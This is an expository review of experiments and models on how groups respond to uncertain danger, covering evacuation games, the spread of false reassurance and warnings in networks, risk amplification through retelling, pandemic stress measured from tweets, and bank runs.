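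| | Disaster strikes | Disaster misses |
|---|---|---|
| At home | 10 points | 0 points |
| In the shelter | 6 points | 2 points |

If a person has to decide immediately, leaving is better when *p* is above one third, because a person who stays loses 10*p* points on average and one who leaves loses 2 + 4*p*. If there is room for everyone, waiting is usually better, since the risk will become clearer. But if there are only five places for 50 people, anyone who waits will probably lose the chance to leave.

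When participants competed individually for five places, the shelter filled within about two seconds. The stated probability of disaster was only 0.3 or 0.4, and the disaster could not strike for the first ten seconds. Taking a place immediately was reasonable at a probability of 0.4, though it looks like panic, because the expected loss was 3.6 points for leaving and 4 for staying.

Schlesinger and colleagues fitted a formula to the same data. In individual trials with room for everyone, the chance of leaving in any half-second was about 0.88*p*^5.41. Over a full second, that is roughly 4% when *p* is 0.5, 24% when it is 0.7 and 75% when it is 0.9. Departures became much more likely as the risk rose, as in 2012, but the rates were higher and did not level off. The shorter trials may have made people react faster. The shape of the curve is more reliable than its exact numbers, which should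 not go directly into a model of a real evacuation.

Even with room for everyone, participants averaged only 91 points in total across these individual trials, compared with an expected 112 for a simulated player that adjusted its strategy after each trial according to what had worked so far. Some participants left in the first few seconds for no apparent reason. This was more common after a trial in which the probability had risen quickly to 1 while many people were still at home, so a miss in one trial seems to have led to false alarms in the next.

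The laboratory setting probably made people rely on the broadcast more than they would in a real emergency. The broadcast gave everyone an accurate probability, updated at least once a second, and participants had no reason to distrust it. Real warnings are often late or vague, and people may turn to their neighbours to work out what they mean. In 2015, dividers between the computers also removed the embarrassment of being seen to leave first.

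Both groups of participants were mostly or entirely students, and the 2015 group was mainly men under 30. Both groups risked points rather than their homes or lives, and could learn from dozens of disasters in a single session.

### When the group decides

In the group trials, participants were in groups of 5 or 25 and could see one another's decisions and ranks, but could not talk. Under the *first-to-go* rule, the whole group left as soon as one member pressed the button. Under *majority vote*, it left once more than half had pressed it, and under *last-to-go*, only when everyone had.

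These rules would change the two errors even if nobody influenced anyone else. Suppose each person, independently, is ready to leave in 20% of harmless incidents and 70% of real disasters. The groups would then leave this often:

| Rule | Harmless, group of 5 | Harmless, group of 25 | Real, group of 5 | Real, group of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person alone | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| First-to-go | 67% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
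| Majority vote | 6% | Under 0.1% | 84% | 98% |
| Last-to-go | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 17% | Under 0.1% |

First-to-go nearly eliminates misses but causes many false alarms, and last-to-go does the opposite. Majority vote reduces both errors, as long as members judge independently and are usually right.

In the experiment, a decision counted as successful if the person was in the shelter when the disaster struck or at home when it missed. People deciding alone succeeded 60.4% of the time. Groups of five did about as well under majority vote (60.7%) and last-to-go (60.8%), and slightly better under first-to-go (65.5%). Groups of 25 succeeded 75% of the time under majority vote, but under the other two rules they did worse than people deciding alone.

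Nguyen, Han and colleagues consider the majority-vote results consistent with Condorcet's jury theorem, which states that a majority of independent judges does better than a single judge if each is right more than half the time. But if the participants' errors had been independent, success rates would have been about 69% in groups of 5 and 86% in groups of 25. A likely reason for the shortfall is that everyone watched the same broadcast and so tended to be wrong at the same time.

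The advantage of large groups under majority vote may also be due to chance, because it comes from 14 trials with two groups each. Even if all 28 group decisions were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 87%, which includes the individual rate. In trials with room for everyone, groups of 5 succeeded 86% of the time, individuals 78% and groups of 25 62%. These comparisons are rough too, because the trials differed in their rules and in how the risk developed.

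With room for everyone, people in groups also pressed the button at lower stated probabilities, averaging 0.65 alone, 0.62 in groups of 5 and 0.59 in groups of 25. The group rules could explain this even if people were no more alarmed. Under majority vote and last-to-go, pressing the button was only a vote, and in a group of 25 an early vote had no effect until at least 12 other people agreed. Under first-to-go, only the quickest member's decision counted, so the recorded decisions were bound to be early. Participants made 29% of their first-to-go decisions in the first half-second step, compared with 7% under last-to-go and 8% under majority vote.

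To check whether people changed their strategy in groups, Schlesinger and colleagues simulated groups whose members behaved as participants did when alone. In one first-to-go trial that ended in a strike, real groups of five left much earlier than the simulated ones. But in another trial with nearly the same sequence of probabilities, far fewer people left, possibly because of what had happened in the trials just before.

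In last-to-go trials with 25 places, several groups agreed unanimously to leave when the simulation predicted they would not. This is some of the best evidence in these experiments that seeing others decide makes people more willing to act, but people may also have voted more readily because a vote alone did not commit them.

The simulation also assumed that everyone followed the same strategy, but under first-to-go a single unusually nervous member can move the whole group. Nguyen, Schlesinger and Carlson (2017), in *Data-Driven Models for Individual and Group Decision Making*, concluded that a model must include individual differences to describe group behaviour accurately. In the 2015 data, adding a term for each participant's personality raised the share of correctly predicted decisions from 80.2% to 85.0%. The sample omits many of the moments when people did nothing, so the 85.0% is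 not a success rate for predicting whole evacuations.

*Modeling individual and group evacuation decisions during wildfires* (Nguyen, Schlesinger and colleagues, 2019) describes the threat as a virtual wildfire and reports the same 85.0%. It apparently draws on the same experiment, so it is not independent confirmation.

The participants' ranks may have given them another reason to watch each other. In the more successful group of 25, higher-ranked members tended to vote earlier under both majority vote and last-to-go, with correlations of about 0.6. Nguyen, Han and colleagues suggest that lower-ranked members may have been waiting for better players to decide. The other group of 25 showed no such pattern, and two groups are too few to tell whether following the better players caused the first group's success.

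## The evacuation game: networks that spread reassurance

In the Santa Barbara experiments, everyone saw the same accurate broadcast. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments* (2020), Shirado, Crawford and Christakis removed the broadcast and told one person in each group the truth. They ran the game with and without a disaster, and also tested people who played alone. They could therefore compare both misses and false alarms in groups with those of people playing alone, which was not possible in the smoke-filled room experiment.

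### How the game works

The researchers recruited players through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small jobs. They placed 2,480 people in 108 networks and had another 168 play alone. Each player started with $2 and could pay $1 at any moment to leave. The game ended without warning after 75 seconds, and in half of the sessions a disaster struck then. Players who avoided a disaster, or never faced one, also earned 10 cents for every other player who had made the right choice, which gave them a reason to pass on accurate information.

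| | Disaster strikes | No disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Player left | $1, plus 10 cents for each other player who left | $1, plus 10 cents for each other player who stayed |
| Player stayed | Nothing | $2, plus 10 cents for each other player who stayed |

In each network, one random player, the informant, learned at the start whether a disaster would strike. The informant's four neighbours knew who the informant was, but everyone else knew only that some players had accurate information. Even the informant did not know when the game would end, so informants who stayed to warn others risked their own money.

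Players communicated with two buttons. Pressing "Safe" turned a player's dot blue on the neighbours' screens for five seconds, and pressing "Danger" turned it red. Players who left could no longer send signals, and their dots stayed grey, so their neighbours did not find out that they had gone. The signals were therefore the only social information in the main experiment, whereas in Santa Barbara it had come only from people's actions.

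Half of the networks were ring lattices and half were random regular networks. Each network had 10, 20, 40 or 60 members, and every member had four ties. Players did not know the size or shape of their network.

### Why leaving pays at even odds

Suppose the chance of a disaster is 50%, and that among the other players *E* will leave and *N* will stay. The average payoffs in dollars are then:

Leaving: 0.5 × (1 + 0.1*E*) + 0.5 × (1 + 0.1*N*) = 1 + 0.05*E* + 0.05*N*

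Staying: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (2 + 0.1*N*) = 1 + 0.05*N*

Leaving is better by 0.05*E*. In a group of 20 where eight of the other 19 will leave, leaving is worth $1.95 on average, compared with $1.55 for staying.

This advantage comes entirely from the bonus. Without it, both choices would be worth $1 on average, although leaving would guarantee the dollar and staying would give an even chance of $2 or nothing. More generally, leaving is better when the probability of disaster is above 1/(2 + 0.1*E*). The threshold is 50% if nobody else will leave and 36% if eight others will.

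Of the 152 uninformed people who played alone, 65 (43%) left. Players were told only that a disaster "may or may not strike", so anyone who put the chance at one in four was probably right to stay. Shirado and colleagues nevertheless describe those who stayed as acting against economic rationality, and suggest that players may have underestimated the risk because disasters are rare in ordinary life.

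### Fewer false alarms, more misses

People in networks left less often than people alone, whether or not a disaster was coming. This was true for every size and shape of network, except that when a disaster was coming, the difference was not statistically significant in ring lattices of 10 and 20 people. No type of network did better than isolated people at escaping a real disaster, although every network had a member who knew about it.

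Shirado and colleagues also calculated accuracy, the share of players who made the right choice across both kinds of session. It was 0.519 for people alone, 0.547 in random networks of 20 and 0.631 in ring lattices of 20. The figure for people alone had to be close to one half. Uninformed people playing alone behave the same way whether or not a disaster is coming, so any tendency to leave raises accuracy in one kind of session as much as it lowers it in the other. The small excess over 0.5 would result if 14 of the 16 informed people who played alone chose correctly.

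Accuracy combines the two errors, but the players' earnings make it possible to estimate them separately. In disaster sessions with 20-person networks, players earned an average of $0.47. If *k* of the 20 leave, average earnings are *k*(0.9 + 0.1*k*)/20, which comes to $0.47 when *k* is about six. Combining this with the accuracy figures gives the following rough estimates, which include the informed players:

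| | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 55% | 41% |
| Networks of 20 (both shapes) | About 69% | About 13% |

For every 100 players, the networks added about 14 misses when there was a disaster and prevented about 28 false alarms when there was none. If disasters strike half the time, the networks do more good than harm unless a miss is more than about twice as harmful as a false alarm, and in a real fire it is usually far more harmful than that.

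In the Carnegie Mellon University news release *Study Questions Benefits of Social Networks in Disasters*, Spice (2020) quotes Shirado as saying that "social networks make things worse". The networks did increase misses, but they made players more accurate overall.

Players in networks also took longer to leave. In groups of 20, those who left did so after an average of 30.1 seconds in random networks and 31.9 seconds in ring lattices, compared with 23.4 seconds for people alone. The delay did not harm them in this game because the disaster never struck before 75 seconds, but an earlier disaster would have caught more of them.

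The two network shapes did not differ reliably when there was no disaster, so most of the gap in accuracy between them must come from disasters. In those, about 17% more of the players in 20-person ring lattices seem to have escaped. Shirado and colleagues attribute this to complex contagion, since overlapping ties expose people to repeated warnings. The difference was statistically significant only in networks of 20, with no sign of it in networks of 40 or 60.

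### How reassurance outnumbers the truth

Players began to reassure one another almost immediately. In *Modeling Duelling Contagions of True and False Information*, Krishna, Shirado and colleagues (2026) re-examined the ring-lattice sessions and found that about 18% of players sent a signal at the start, when they had had little or no chance to copy anyone. In disaster sessions, "Safe" made up 72% of these first signals in networks of 10 and 95% in networks of 60.

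In a 60-person network, that means about ten people signalled at once and nearly all of them signalled "Safe". Only three disaster sessions had ring lattices of this size, so the 95% is imprecise, but the pattern was similar in the smaller networks. Within ten seconds, "Safe" signals covered about 40% of players in 20-person networks that faced a disaster and about 60% in those that did not. Coverage then stayed near those levels.

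To find out why people sent signals without any information, Shirado and colleagues questioned about 160 other people who had played the game in a classroom. Some had pressed "Danger" because they "just got nervous and panicked". Others had pressed "Safe" because they reasoned that no news is good news.

That reasoning is wrong in this game because an informant has as much reason to announce safety as danger, so silence is equally likely whether or not there is a disaster. Suppose news reaches a player within ten seconds in 30% of disasters and 30% of harmless games. The player then hears nothing in 70% of each, so after ten seconds of silence the chance of a disaster is still 50%.

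People who misread silence in the smoke-filled room stayed in their seats, but a player who misreads it in the evacuation game can press "Safe", which looks like a report to their neighbours. Most neighbours cannot tell whether the signal came from someone who knew, so they may repeat it. The informant has no tie to 15 of the players in a network of 20, or to 55 in a network of 60.

Some true warnings failed at the first step. Because a signal lasted only five seconds, players often paused and then sent it again to make sure others had noticed. When informants did this, some of their neighbours took the pause for doubt and did not pass the warning on. Before leaving, other players sent a "Danger" signal and waited to see if their neighbours copied it. Most said they needed more evidence to leave than to send a signal. According to Spice, Shirado thought part of the problem was that players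 did not realise how much their strategies differed.

"Safe" signals spread significantly faster than "Danger" signals, while the researchers detected no difference in speed between true and false signals. The faster spread of "Safe" signals may overstate how readily people copied reassurance, because the analysis counts a signal as part of a chain if a neighbour had already sent the same one, even if the player would have sent it anyway. More people pressed "Safe" than "Danger" unprompted, so chains of "Safe" signals would have appeared to grow faster even if nobody had copied anyone.

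### What a hazard ratio of 0.60 means

Shirado and colleagues then estimated how each signal on a player's screen changed the *hazard* of leaving, which is the rate at which players still in the game leave at a given moment. A hazard ratio is one such rate divided by another. Each "Safe" signal from a neighbour had a hazard ratio of 0.60, so a player who saw one such signal left at 60% of the rate of a similar player who saw none. The rate falls to 36% (0.60 × 0.60) with two signals and to 13% with four.

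A ratio of 0.60 applies to the rate at which people leave, so it does not mean that 40% fewer people leave by the end. Suppose that without any "Safe" signals, players would leave at a constant rate, with 43% gone within 75 seconds, as happened among people alone. If they saw one "Safe" signal throughout, 28% would leave. With two it would be 18%, and with all four neighbours signalling "Safe" it would be 7%.

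A single press of the button lasts only five seconds and, at the same constant rate, lowers the chance of leaving in that time from 3.7% to 2.2%. Reassurance keeps many people in the game only when neighbours send it repeatedly.

A "Danger" signal had a larger effect on behaviour than a "Safe" signal, in line with other experiments in which people copy protective action more than inaction. Reassurance therefore prevailed because there was so much of it.

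The 0.60 is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the comparison between networks and people alone. The researchers randomly assigned people to conditions but did not control who received which signals. Their model also counts a "Safe" signal from a known informant the same as one from a player who was guessing, so part of the effect may be a sensible response to good information.

False reassurance is probably not the only reason people in networks stayed. Few of them left even when they received no signals. Someone playing alone has nothing to wait for, but a player in a network knows that somebody else knows the truth and that word of it may arrive at any moment. Waiting can therefore make sense, as it does in Chamley and Gale's investment model. Players who wait for a warning that never comes are still there when the disaster strikes. This would also explain why those who did leave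 took longer.

Watching neighbours and pressing buttons may have distracted players too. Shirado and colleagues reply that evacuation varied with the size and shape of the network, which players could not see. That rules out distraction as the full explanation, but distraction that was the same in every network could still account for some of the gap between players in networks and those who played alone. A group that could see and send meaningless signals would have been a better comparison.

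### When departures become visible

In the main experiment, players who left stopped sending signals, and their neighbours did not know why. Shirado and colleagues tested two changes to this with another 1,280 people in 64 groups of 20. In one version, players could keep sending signals after leaving, so informants no longer had to choose between saving themselves and warning others. In the other, players who left disappeared from their neighbours' screens, so the neighbours could see that they had gone.

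The additional information increased successful evacuations in random networks, but in ring lattices it increased false alarms, possibly because people in ring lattices of this size had already done nearly as well in disasters as people alone, which left less room for improvement. Even so, people in networks were less likely overall to leave than people alone.

The researchers also tested 420 more people in ring lattices with a few long-distance shortcuts and in random networks where some people had more ties than others. Neither structure meaningfully increased correct evacuations. In a further test, making it cheaper to leave was not enough to get people in networks to go.

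### How much of the loss is social

Shirado and colleagues calculate that miscommunication cost each player $2.43 in disaster sessions. In a 20-person group with no disaster, each player can earn at most $3.90, made up of the original $2 and 10 cents for each of the 19 others. If a disaster strikes and everyone leaves in time, each player pays the unavoidable $1 cost of leaving and earns $2.90. Players in disaster sessions earned $0.47, which is $2.43 less.

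This compares the networks with perfect communication rather than with the isolated benchmark. If 20 people faced the disaster separately, with one of them informed and the rest leaving as often as the solitary players did, they would earn about $0.83 each under the same payment rules. Being in a network therefore cost players about 36 cents each. Isolated people would also have missed out on the other $2.07, which players could have gained if everyone had learned what the informant knew.

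The calculation also leaves out the sessions without a disaster. Based on the estimated error rates, players in networks earned about $3.52 in those sessions, while isolated people would have earned about $2.70. Across both kinds of session, players in networks earned roughly 23 cents more on average than isolated people would have. These figures are approximate, but isolated people would earn more only if disasters were considerably more common or a miss cost much more than in the game.

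Shirado and colleagues add that the "socially caused loss" grows with network size. Part of this growth comes from the payment rules. Larger groups give each player more people to earn a bonus from, so a player in a group of 60 could earn up to $6.90 in a disaster. The measured loss would therefore rise even if the same proportion of players escaped.

### Learning whom to believe

The players in this experiment were strangers who met once. In a real neighbourhood or office, people may know from earlier scares whose warnings to trust. In *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* (Shirado, 2022), 2,786 people played similar games, most of them for four rounds, in groups that averaged 15.5 people. The main comparison covered 120 groups. Some people played without communicating, others in fixed networks, and the rest could change their ties between rounds.

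Ties in this version were one-way, so one player could see another's signals without being seen in return. Nobody knew who the informant was, but in the main comparison it was the same person in every round. After each round, players learned whether they had chosen correctly and how the group had done. In the groups with changeable ties, the software then picked 40% of all pairs at random and let players in those pairs add or drop a tie.

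Groups that could change their ties became better at making the right choice, even after Shirado controlled for group size. In the first round with a disaster, false "Safe" signals spread further than true warnings. In later rounds, the warnings spread further. Players kept offering unfounded reassurance and still started more chains of "Safe" signals than of "Danger" signals, but others became less inclined to pass the reassurance on.

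To test whether the improvement came from the shape of the networks that players had built, Shirado copied the final networks of 40 groups and placed 567 newcomers in them for a single round. The newcomers gained nothing from these networks. A good network seems to have helped only people with the experience to interpret its signals. The test does not show whether experience with the other players or with the game mattered, because the newcomers had neither.

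Experience also had a drawback, because earlier danger made people more receptive to warnings, including unnecessary ones. Krishna and colleagues analysed 40 of the groups and report that early disasters had an especially strong effect. When disasters struck in rounds one and three, most players did not settle on "Safe" in the harmless rounds that followed.

Social learning can also correct a bias that most members of a group share. In *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* (Toyokawa and Gaissmaier, 2022), people chose repeatedly between a safe payment and a gamble. In one version, the safe option paid about 150 points each time. The gamble paid 50 points 70% of the time and 550 points otherwise, an average of 200. People who start with a few bad results tend to give up on the gamble and never find out that it is the better option.

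Moderate copying can get players out of this trap even when most of the group avoids the gamble. Suppose a disappointed player would choose the gamble 10% of the time when acting alone, and 30% of the group is choosing it. If the player gives the group's choices a weight of one quarter, the probability rises to 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 30%, or 15%. By trying the gamble more often, the player has more chance to discover the larger payments. As more people return to the gamble, others see it chosen more often and become more likely to choose it too.

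Strong conformity can have the opposite effect. In the model, players may exaggerate the majority, so a 70% majority has almost as much influence as a unanimous group. At one such setting, the same player's probability of choosing the gamble falls to about 8%.

Toyokawa and Gaissmaier tested the model on 585 people, 185 of whom played alone and 400 in groups of two to eight. They estimated that participants gave others' choices a weight of only about 8% to 12%. Those who copied more chose the better gamble more often, but copying was too weak to make most people prefer that gamble. In a version where the gamble paid less than the safe option on average, social learning made results slightly worse.

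Like the gamble, evacuation often wastes effort but occasionally prevents a large loss. Participants in this experiment, however, could learn about an option only by choosing it. Players in the repeated evacuation game learned after each round whether a disaster had struck, even if they had left, so a lack of feedback could not trap them in the same way. In the standard evacuation game, players also could not see who had left, so they had no minority to copy.

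### A model of competing messages

Most models of how information spreads follow one message at a time. Krishna and colleagues built one in which reassurance and warnings compete. Everyone begins undecided except for a few initial believers. Let *r* be the number of a person's neighbours who are currently voicing reassurance and *w* the number voicing a warning. At each step, an undecided person accepts one of the messages with these probabilities:

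Reassurance: βα*r*/(α*r* + *w*) + αγ

Warning: β*w*/(α*r* + *w*) + γ

Here β is the overall rate of spread, which the researchers set at 0.3, and γ is the chance of coming to believe something unprompted, set at 0.01. The bias α measures how much more readily people accept good news. The researchers set it at 1.3 because 57% of uninformed people who played alone had stayed. If two neighbours are voicing each message, an undecided person has an 18% chance of accepting the reassurance and a 14% chance of accepting the warning.

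People in the model do not always say what they believe. Krishna and colleagues draw on the "spiral of silence", a theory from communication research that people who think they are in the minority keep quiet, which makes their side look even smaller. Each person has a fixed tendency to self-censor, between 0 and 1, and speaks only when their confidence is above it. Confidence rises when most of the neighbours who are speaking agree with the person and falls when most disagree.

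For example, a person believes the warning and has an underlying confidence score of 0.5. Three neighbours voice reassurance and one voices the warning, so the balance of opinion is (1 − 3)/4, or −0.5. The person's score falls to 0, and they go silent. If three neighbours voiced the warning and one voiced reassurance, the score would rise to 1. On the model's scale, that is a confidence of 0.46, well above the average self-censorship tendency of 0.28, so most people would speak.

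Krishna and colleagues describe the spread of belief in their model as complex contagion, but their formula includes little of the reinforcement that the term implies. If all the neighbours who speak give the same message, the chance of accepting it from them is 30%, whether one neighbour speaks or four. Extra supporters matter only if someone else is giving the opposite message.

The researchers compared the model with the signals that 1,240 people sent in the ring-lattice sessions of the 2020 experiment. They looked at when each signal peaked, how many people ended up sending it, and how its use changed over time. They found no statistically significant difference between the model and the players in networks of 20, 40 and 60 people. In networks of 10, the model incorrectly predicted both the final share of "Safe" signals in disasters and how the signals changed over time.

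This is weaker support than it seems. Each simulation started with the actual share of players who signalled at the start and the proportion who signalled "Safe", so the initial lead was given to the model rather than predicted by it. With only three sessions per condition in networks of 60 and four in networks of 40, a test can also easily miss a real difference. The model failed in networks of 10, where the test was strongest, with 12 sessions per condition. It also describes only what people believe and say, not how many leave.

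In repeated games, the bias α changes with experience. One disaster lowers it from 1.3 to about 1.06, and one harmless round raises it to about 1.59. Krishna and colleagues say that bad experiences should change the bias more than good ones, but their formula changes it by the same factor in both cases. The formula also gives the second round half as much weight as the first, so the strong effect of early disasters in the simulations partly results from this assumption.

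They then used the model to study who should speak first in a crisis. They simulated random networks of 1,000 people in which 5% initially believed a true warning and 5% believed a false reassurance. Those who believed the reassurance were always selected at random, while those who believed the warning were either a random selection, the people most prone to self-censorship, or the people least prone to it. The table shows the share of the population that ended up believing the warning.

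| Who first believes the warning | Sparse networks | Dense networks |
|---|---|---|
| People most prone to self-censorship | 31% | 24% |
| Random people | 43% | 38% |
| People least prone to self-censorship | 51% | 53% |

The choice of early speakers mattered more in dense networks, where it changed the outcome by 29 percentage points instead of 20. A small number of outside experts who never censored themselves also helped. In sparse networks, adding experts equal to 2% of the population, each with four contacts, was enough to change the outcome. In dense networks, it took 5% for at least half of the population to believe the warning.

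The model probably exaggerates the value of speaking early, because people in it never change their minds once they accept a message. Those who accept an early message can't be won over by a later one. Real players could change course, and Shirado and colleagues show one who signalled "Safe", later "Danger", and finally left.

The simulations also assume that the warning is true, but the equations don't depend on this. Outspoken people who wrongly believed in a danger would convince just as many others. Encouraging reluctant people to speak up early would therefore reduce misses when they are well informed, but it would also give more influence to players who pressed "Danger" only because they were nervous.

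## Over-reaction: when alarm spreads further than the danger

In the evacuation game, players reassured one another without any information, and fewer of them left than if they had played alone. Groups can also over-react. After a disease outbreak or a rumour about a bank, people may empty the shops or withdraw their savings on a scale the danger would not justify.

### Copying action more than inaction

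Moussaïd, Toyokawa and Kurvers studied how protective behaviour passes between people in pairs after either a brief, intense shock or a longer, milder one. Their experiment, published in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B* in 2026, had 210 participants. People copied protective behaviour more strongly than inaction, especially after the brief shock. When the researchers simulated long chains of people who copy in this way, protective behaviour grew into large cascades. People also stayed vigilant long after the shock.

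These cascades occurred in simulations built from pairs of people, so they depend on the assumption that the tenth person in a chain copies much as the second does. They may also not be over-reactions, because staying vigilant after a shock is a mistake only if another shock is unlikely. Moussaïd and colleagues suggest that copying can help people adjust quickly in a crisis.

A similar bias appears when people decide whether to gamble. Pan, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct patterns of social contagion under risk and ambiguity*, asked 40 people to choose repeatedly between a sure sum and a gamble with known odds. Participants also watched the choices of two supposed earlier players, a cautious one who gambled about 25% of the time and a daring one who gambled about 75%. Participants' choices shifted towards both players. The shift towards the cautious player grew by 0.45 units for each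 extra unit of distance between the participant's attitude to risk and that player's. For the daring player it grew by only 0.07 units, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A replication with 61 people gave 0.43 and 0.12.

In a second experiment, a grey mask hid some of the odds, and the bias towards caution did not reliably appear. The pooled data from that experiment and its replication do not show whether a small bias remains. Real emergencies rarely come with stated odds, so they resemble the second experiment more than the first.

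Even a strong tendency to copy action does not guarantee that alarm will spread, because people usually see much more inaction than action. Suppose each person in a long line watches only the person in front. Let *a* be the share who would act alone, *u* the amount by which seeing someone act raises that share, and *d* the amount by which seeing someone do nothing lowers it. Far down the line, the share acting settles at

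*r* = (*a* − *d*)/(1 − *u* − *d*).

This is higher than *a* only if *u*/*d* is greater than (1 − *a*)/*a*. If 10% of people would act alone, seeing action must have more than nine times the effect of seeing inaction.

| | Act when alone | Act after seeing action | Act after seeing inaction | Act far down the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire alarm, real room (Kinateder and Warren) | 68% | 92% | 12% | 60% |
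| Fire alarm, virtual room (Kinateder and Warren) | 36% | 60% | 24% | 38% |
| Invented example, calm population | 10% | 50% | 2% | 4% |
| Invented example, alarmed population | 50% | 90% | 42% | 81% |

The last column is calculated, and the fire alarm rates come from only 25 people per condition. In the two invented examples, people copy others in the same way, with *u* at 40 percentage points and *d* at 8, but watching others reduces action in the calm population and increases it in the alarmed one. A shock that makes more people willing to act alone can therefore turn a group that dampens alarm into one that amplifies it, even if nobody changes how they respond to others.

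### How a warning changes as people pass it on

People also spread alarm by talking. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) ran 15 chains of up to ten people each. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six articles about triclosan, a widely used antibacterial agent with disputed side effects, and then discussed it with the second person, who discussed it with the third, and so on.

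Most of the information disappeared along the way. In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen of them remained after the next conversation, and three reached the end, all distorted. The chains also diverged in topic, with one focusing on Greenpeace protests and another on breastfeeding.

Reassuring statements disappeared faster than alarming ones. According to the fitted curves, reassuring statements had fallen to 11% of their starting number by the tenth position, and alarming ones to 24%. A conversation that started evenly balanced would therefore end up about 69% alarming, even though it would contain fewer alarming statements than at the start.

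It is less clear that listeners became more worried. Moussaïd and colleagues scored each person's perceived risk from 0 to 1 and each message by its share of alarming statements. The line that best fits the results is

change in perceived risk = 0.45 × (message − initial view) − 0.14.

People moved towards the message they heard, but the −0.14 means that perceived risk fell when the message matched their initial view. The average initial view was about 0.65, so even a 95% alarming message would have left the average person very slightly less worried than before. This comparison is rough because participants did not know about triclosan beforehand, and the first questionnaire asked about chemicals in food and cosmetics in general. Still, the experiment is better evidence that messages became one-sided than that people became more afraid.

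The researchers' simulations leave out the −0.14 and assume that worried speakers tend to add alarming statements and drop reassuring ones, while calm speakers do the reverse. (The printed rule has these probabilities the wrong way round.) If everyone starts with a perceived risk of 0.65 and the first message has ten statements of each kind, the message is on average about 60% alarming after ten retellings and almost entirely alarming after 30. If everyone starts at 0.35 instead, the message becomes reassuring at the same rate. Retelling can thus exaggerate a group's existing leaning. But the simulated messages stay roughly the same length, while the real conversations lost nearly three quarters of their statements, so a real message might disappear before it became so extreme.

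### Measuring a whole country's alarm

Chu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Social Amplification Dominates Collective Hazard Response*, tried to estimate how much of a population's distress comes from a hazard and how much from other people. In the simplest version of their model, each person *i* is either calm (*y*ᵢ = 0) or stressed (*y*ᵢ = 1), and tends towards the state that gives the lower value of

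α Σ [(*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ)² − *c* *y*ᵢ*y*ⱼ] + (1 − α) Σ (*x*ⱼ − *y*ᵢ)².

The first sum covers the people whose moods affect person *i*, and adds a penalty when *i*'s mood differs from theirs. The second covers possible sources of harm, which in a pandemic are the person's contacts, with *x*ⱼ equal to 1 if a contact is infected and 0 if not. The weight α sets the importance of each social tie relative to each source of harm. If *c* is positive, stress is more contagious than calm.

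Averaged over a population, the model predicts that more than half of people will be stressed when

*ck*ₛ/2 > *k*ₕ(1 − 2*p*)(1 − α)/α.

Here *k*ₛ is the average number of social ties, *k*ₕ is the average number of contacts who could be infected, and *p* is the share of those contacts who are infected. In one set of simulations, Chu and colleagues used 20 ties of each kind, with α at 0.67 and *c* at 0.70. With those values, a majority becomes stressed once 14% of contacts are infected. If stress and calm were equally contagious, the threshold would be 50%.

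Chu and colleagues then estimated α and *c* for each US state during the COVID-19 pandemic. They collected tweets with hashtags such as #covid and used a language model to classify them as affected, unaffected or irrelevant. Each state's stress level was the share of its relevant tweets classified as affected. They had enough data for two months, August 2020 and December 2021. They took *p* from infection rates and the average number of social ties, about 172, from the Twitter follow network.

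The average estimate of α is above 0.5 in all 50 states, from 0.56 in Virginia to 0.83 in Iowa. Chu and colleagues state that social influence outweighed the hazard in "over 80%" of states, presumably using a stricter test than an average above 0.5. But α applies to each tie separately, so the two influences are not necessarily equal at 0.5. If a person has 172 social ties and 20 contacts who could be infected, an α of 0.5 gives the social ties more than eight times the total weight of the contacts.

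A more serious problem is that the hazard in the model affects people only through infections among their own contacts. The model therefore cannot account for someone who is frightened by the news, an official warning or the loss of a job, and fitting it attributes that person's stress to social influence. With the average estimates for any of the 50 states, the condition above holds even if nobody is infected, provided people have fewer than about 90 contacts at home, work and school. A high α and a low *c* can also produce the same stress level as the reverse, so neither estimate is very precise.

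Tweets can show whether mood differs between places or changes over time, but only among people who post about the hazard. The language model classified just 76% of test tweets correctly, although the estimates allow for these errors. The data do not link individual users' moods, so they cannot show whether people caught stress from one another or reacted separately to the same event. They also do not show whether anyone took protective action or how much stress would have been reasonable. The study is therefore weak evidence that Americans over-reacted to the pandemic.

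### When leaving creates the danger

Withdrawing money from a bank can cause the loss that depositors fear, because each withdrawal during a run makes the bank's failure more likely. In the Santa Barbara experiments, by contrast, each departure used up a shelter place but did not make the disaster more likely.

Suppose 100 people have each deposited $100 in a bank, which has lent the money out. If the bank can wait for borrowers to repay, it will have $11,000, or $110 for each depositor. If it has to sell all its loans today, it will get only $7,000. The bank pays $100 to anyone who asks until the money runs out.

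| One depositor's choice | Everyone else stays | Everyone else withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | $110 | $0 |
| Withdraw | $100 | $70 on average |

If everyone withdraws, 70 people get $100 each and 30 get nothing. Staying is best if the others stay, and withdrawing is best if they withdraw, so either pattern can sustain itself. If *q* is the probability that everyone else withdraws, withdrawing is better when 100(1 − *q*) + 70*q* > 110(1 − *q*), or *q* > 1/8. So even a depositor who knows that the bank is sound should withdraw if there is more than a 12.5% chance that everyone else will.

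Withdrawing can also become rational before everyone else does it. To pay out $100, the bank must sell loans that would eventually have brought in $157. Once 18 people have withdrawn, those who remain can expect less than $100 each, so they do better by withdrawing even if nobody else follows. That number works like one of Granovetter's thresholds, but it comes from the bank's finances and does not depend on fear of going first.

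A bank run also blurs the distinction between false alarms and misses. A rumour about a sound bank is a false alarm at first, but if enough people act on it, anyone who ignores it loses their money. An announcement that the bank is sound may not stop the run, because depositors also need to believe that others will stay. If deposit insurance guarantees everyone $100, staying is never worse than withdrawing, whatever the others do.

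*Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023) examined Twitter's role in the distress of US banks around the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March 2023. During the run, the third of banks that had been most exposed to Twitter beforehand lost 6.6 percentage points more of their stock market value. The banks' uninsured deposits and the losses on their assets did not explain the gap. Banks with greater exposure also had larger outflows of uninsured deposits in the first quarter of 2023.

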